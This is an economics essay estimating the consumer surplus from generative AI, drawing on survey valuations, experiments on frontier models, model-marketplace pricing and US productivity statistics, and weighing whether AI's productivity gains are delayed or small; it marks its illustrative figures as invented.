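Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. Four leading companies earned about $7 billion in US revenue from it that year. Collis concludes that about 93 percent of the gains ($97 billion of $104 billion) went to consumers. Because the companies also had costs, they gained at most their revenue, so on these figures the users' share was at least 93 percent. But when a company sells below cost, its investors pay for part of what its users gain.

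### What people would accept to give up chatbots

Consumer surplus is hard to observe when the price is zero, so economists ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one amount, which a computer picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. Someone who gives up a paid tool also saves the subscription fee, so the answer should already account for that fee.

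The economists then fitted a curve to the answers. The share of users who would refuse an offer of *p* dollars is

1 / (1 + (*p*/*m*)^β),

where *m* is the median value, at which half would refuse, and β sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The area under the curve from $0 to $500 gives the mean, which was $124.50 a month. With about 115 million adult users under 65,

$124.50 × 115 million × 12 months = about $172 billion a year.

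The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. Respondents didn't actually have to give up AI, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones. The question also asks about one person losing AI while everyone else keeps it. An office worker might demand $500 mainly because giving up AI would mean falling behind colleagues, which wouldn't happen if they all lost it together.

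### Why the mean is eleven times the median

The median was only $11.40, so half of users would have given up AI for a month for that amount or less. If every user valued a month of AI at the median, the yearly total would be about $16 billion.

The published mean and median are enough to reconstruct the curve, with β at about 0.41. On that curve, the quarter of users who value AI most, at more than about $200 a month, account for roughly 86 percent of the total value, and the half who value it least for about 1 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that frequency of use was the best predictor of a high valuation. The median valuation was $36.90 higher among regular users than infrequent ones. People who used AI at work also valued it more, but a college degree made no significant difference.

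The total therefore depends heavily on people at the top, whose values the survey measures worst. The economists counted nobody's value as more than $500. Extending or shortening the same curve changes the answer a great deal:

| Highest monthly value counted | Mean per user | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500, as published | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |

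The cap makes the published estimate conservative, but two other problems could make it too high. The reconstructed curve implies that 17 or 18 percent of users would refuse $500, but 12 percent of the people offered that amount refused it. Some people may also refuse any offer without thinking about it. If 5 percent of people did this, they would add $25 to the mean and $35 billion to the total.

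The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total gain to users at $183 billion for July 2026, up 58 percent in a year. All of the growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly. Newcomers may value AI less than people who adopted it early.

### Whether these gains are spillovers

Most of the $172 billion is a gain to users rather than a spillover, but a government still has a reason to care about it. In the earlier example of a research project, the company ignored any benefit it couldn't collect, including what its own customers gain beyond the price. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the social returns from major advances in the late twentieth century. A company might therefore turn down a worthwhile project even if every beneficiary were a customer.

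Users' gains can spill over to people who don't use AI. If a nurse uses a chatbot to catch a dangerous drug combination, the patient benefits. Harms can spill over too, as when a student with an AI-written essay wins a prize over someone who wrote his own. The survey doesn't measure either kind of spillover, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that it also leaves out AI's effects on scientific discovery and on people's expertise.

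### What the newest models add

The survey compares today's AI with no AI, but the case for supporting the next frontier model depends only on what that model would add. Only the first row of the table below comes from the survey. The losses per user in the other rows are invented.

| What users would have instead | Loss per user per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | $124.50 | $172 billion |
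| Last year's models | $15 | $21 billion |
| The best current open-weight models | $10 | $14 billion |
| A rival company's newest model | $1 | $1.4 billion |

With these numbers, the benefit falls by 88 percent if the alternative is last year's models and by more than 99 percent if only one company's model is missing. The survey gives some support for the second comparison. People who used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude placed similar values on AI, so most could probably switch without losing much.

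The average value rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, which gives a rough idea of what eight months of progress was worth. Even if better models caused the whole rise, it would come to about $37 billion a year, or a fifth of the total. Some of the rise presumably came from people learning to use the tools. But better models may also have attracted some of the new users, and this calculation doesn't count that effect.

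*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment that offers a more direct comparison. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were given realistic tasks from their professions, some without AI and the rest each with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, and each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by 8 percent.

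An 8 percent cut in time means 8.7 percent more work per minute. If the gain from the newest model is 81 percent, the gain from last year's would have been about 67 percent. The improvement over last year's model would then account for 14 of the 81 percentage points, or a little under a fifth. That share may be too high, because Merali treated the group without AI as if it had a model from November 2022, so some of the apparent effect of newer models could come from having AI at all.

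Larger models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not produce better work than people using smaller models, perhaps because participants stopped once the result seemed good enough. Participants also used a simple chat window with few tools, and AI helped them much less with tasks that required several programs. Newer models can carry out long tasks by themselves, so frontier models may be worth much more to someone who delegates a whole project than to someone who wants help with a paragraph.

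### Who pays for the best models

Spending is another test of how much users value AI. *State of AI* (2026) used unusually detailed data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many competing models. It found that expensive closed models were still heavily used there, and that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This suggests that some customers think the best models are worth the extra cost. But it compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so it doesn't show how customers would react if one model's price changed.

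OpenRouter's customers have since moved toward cheaper models. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the text on the site. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of words), compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 percent as well. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would save $25 billion a year worldwide. By July 2026, the four leading American laboratories' closed models had 23 percent of the traffic, though their total use was still growing.

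In March 2026, fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used open models, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). The rest may stay with closed models for convenience rather than for the newest model's abilities. The experienced buyers on OpenRouter seem to use cheap models for most of their work and pay for the best ones when a task is difficult. Token counts don't measure how much those difficult tasks are worth.

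### Today's cheap models and yesterday's frontier

Supporters of frontier research can reply that comparing the newest model with last year's is unfair, because last year's model was once the frontier. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold fall in the price of using AI models. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times more efficient each year. A model that only large companies can afford now may soon have a cheap equivalent.

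This reply changes the calculation considerably. Suppose each year of progress adds $15 a month to the value each user gets, and all frontier developers stop for one year and then continue at the same pace. Users lose $21 billion in the first year and in every later year, because they stay one year behind where they would have been. Over ten years the loss is $207 billion, or about $160 billion at a 5 percent discount rate.

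The argument is strongest for the frontier as a whole, since rivals would soon make up for the loss of any one company. It also assumes that each new generation will add as much as the last. Many people who use chatbots to find recipes or edit letters may already have a model that is good enough. Prices may also fall unevenly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* warns of a divided market in which basic models are nearly free but the most capable ones remain too expensive for most people.

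### AI and national productivity

Very little of the $172 billion appears in gross domestic product, because most users pay nothing. AI's effect on paid work is easier to look for in official statistics, because if AI helps workers produce more, labor productivity (output per hour) should rise.

American productivity has grown faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s, but the pattern isn't clear evidence that AI is the cause. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and later releases, including a revised 2025 figure reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

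| Period | Productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to late 2025 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6% |

The last figure, from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), is weak evidence of a boom because it covers a single quarter. Growth over the whole year was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the previous three quarters must have averaged about 1.6 percent. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, so the recent pace is ordinary and the 2010s were unusually slow.

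Brynjolfsson believes that the gains from AI have begun. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarizes his argument in the Financial Times. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, while the government cut its estimate of job growth by 403,000. He argued that companies had spent years preparing to use AI and were entering a "harvest phase". Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that he has also bet $400 against the economist Robert Gordon, taking the optimistic side on productivity growth this decade.

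Brynjolfsson's figure is close to one official measure. Growth in output per hour from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was first reported as 2.8 percent, then revised to 2.5 percent. But the annual average for 2025 was lower, and well below the 3.0 percent of 2024, so it is hard to see gains from AI beginning in 2025. The Decoder objects that spending on data centers, rather than the use of AI, may have raised output. That spending would raise output per hour only if it moved work into industries that produce more per hour than average, which is possible but not certain. Brynjolfsson also has a financial interest, because he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

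Timing is a bigger problem for his case. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, dates the faster growth to the middle of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release and while AI investment was still small. Americans were starting businesses and changing jobs at unusually high rates around then, which is another possible explanation. Carollo and colleagues also think that the improvement mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on the national figures has been small.

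Comparisons between industries are slightly more encouraging. Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, found that industries with more AI use had larger improvements after 2019, but chance could explain the relationship. The relationship became more than twice as strong when he left out retail, which improved a lot while using little AI. He warns against relying on that version, since dropping the case that doesn't fit can often strengthen a result. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found a positive effect on productivity in its main model, but a less robust one in an alternative.

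Even if AI is raising productivity, workers may not benefit. Economists told Marketplace in November 2026 that output was strong and hours were growing slowly, yet wages were not keeping up with inflation. Workers' share of business output had fallen to 53.8 percent by the end of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947.

### Why the gains might come late

General-purpose technologies have often taken decades to pay off. Rinehart (2026) gives two examples in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, his testimony to the Senate banking committee. American factories began adopting electricity in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until about 1920, and the switch was complete only in the 1940s. The largest gains came after manufacturers redesigned factories that they had built around one central engine. Farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s,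 but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt, where farmers needed more versatile machines.

Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock call the resulting pattern a productivity J-curve. Suppose a company has 100 employees who make 100 units a day, and it assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent, even though the five are building something valuable. Accountants count their pay as a cost but don't count the redesign as an investment. When the redesign is finished, the five return to production and the 100 employees make 110 units a day. Measured productivity is now too high, because part of the output comes from an asset that nobody recorded. Syverson says that for some earlier technologies the period of undercounting lasted well over a decade.

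Surveys suggest that most companies are still in the early stages of using AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that American executives reported wide but shallow use of AI and perceived larger gains than were measured. In an experiment that Rinehart describes, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools from early 2025 had made them 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. That test was small and used older models. Among 5,179 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 percent on average and by about 34 percent for novices.

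The economist Daron Acemoglu explains the weak national data differently. He expects the total gain from AI to be small. His rule is that the gain to the whole economy roughly equals the cost saving in the work AI affects multiplied by that work's share of the economy. If AI cut costs by 15 percent in work that made up 5 percent of the economy, the gain would be 0.75 percent. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that Acemoglu's own figures give a gain of less than 0.66 percent over ten years. Goldman Sachs economists, who assumed that AI would affect far more work, forecast a 7 percent increase in world output over a similar period.

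Acemoglu's estimate is so low that data could contradict it fairly soon. Productivity growth is now about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the 2010s. If AI caused even half of that increase, its contribution would exceed his ten-year total in two years. He also assumes that AI can do only certain kinds of tasks, so his estimate could become outdated as models learn to do more.

### How to tell delay from absence

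A promise of later gains can excuse any disappointing result, and supporters of Apollo could have made the same promise, though Kantor and Whalley found little sign of late gains from the moon program by 1992. The J-curve does make predictions, however, and they differ from what one would expect if AI simply had little effect:

| Comparison | If the gains are delayed | If there is little to gain |
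|---|---|---|
| Industries with heavy and light AI use | The productivity gap widens beyond its earlier trend | The gap follows its earlier trend |
| Companies that redesigned their work early and similar ones that didn't | The early ones dip, then pull ahead | The early ones bear the cost and never pull ahead |
| Industries that invested more and less in AI | Those that invested more improve several years later | Investment doesn't predict improvement |
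| Deep and shallow use within similar companies | Deep users gain more over time | Even deep users gain little |

The first and third comparisons use indicators that Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) proposed for the Federal Reserve in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. As of July 2026, productivity was growing faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, but the gap had been fairly steady for years. Soto et al. concluded that the country was still building AI capacity and had not yet seen a broad change in the economy. A widening gap would not by itself show that AI had raised productivity, because exposed industries such as finance and information might have pulled ahead without it.

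There may be early signs of change. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reported in November that output per worker was climbing fast in a few industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls were shrinking. AI is probably helping if those industries keep raising their output, but the improvement should fade if they have mainly cut staff after overhiring.

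The second comparison would be the most convincing, because companies in the same industry face similar customers and prices. It needs a deadline, or supporters could always say the gains need more time. If companies that thoroughly reorganized around AI in 2025 are no more productive than similar competitors by 2035, delay will be a poor explanation for the missing gains, even allowing for the long J-curves of earlier technologies. If they are ahead, comparing those that kept buying the newest models with those that stayed with older or open-weight ones would show how much of the gain depended on frontier models.
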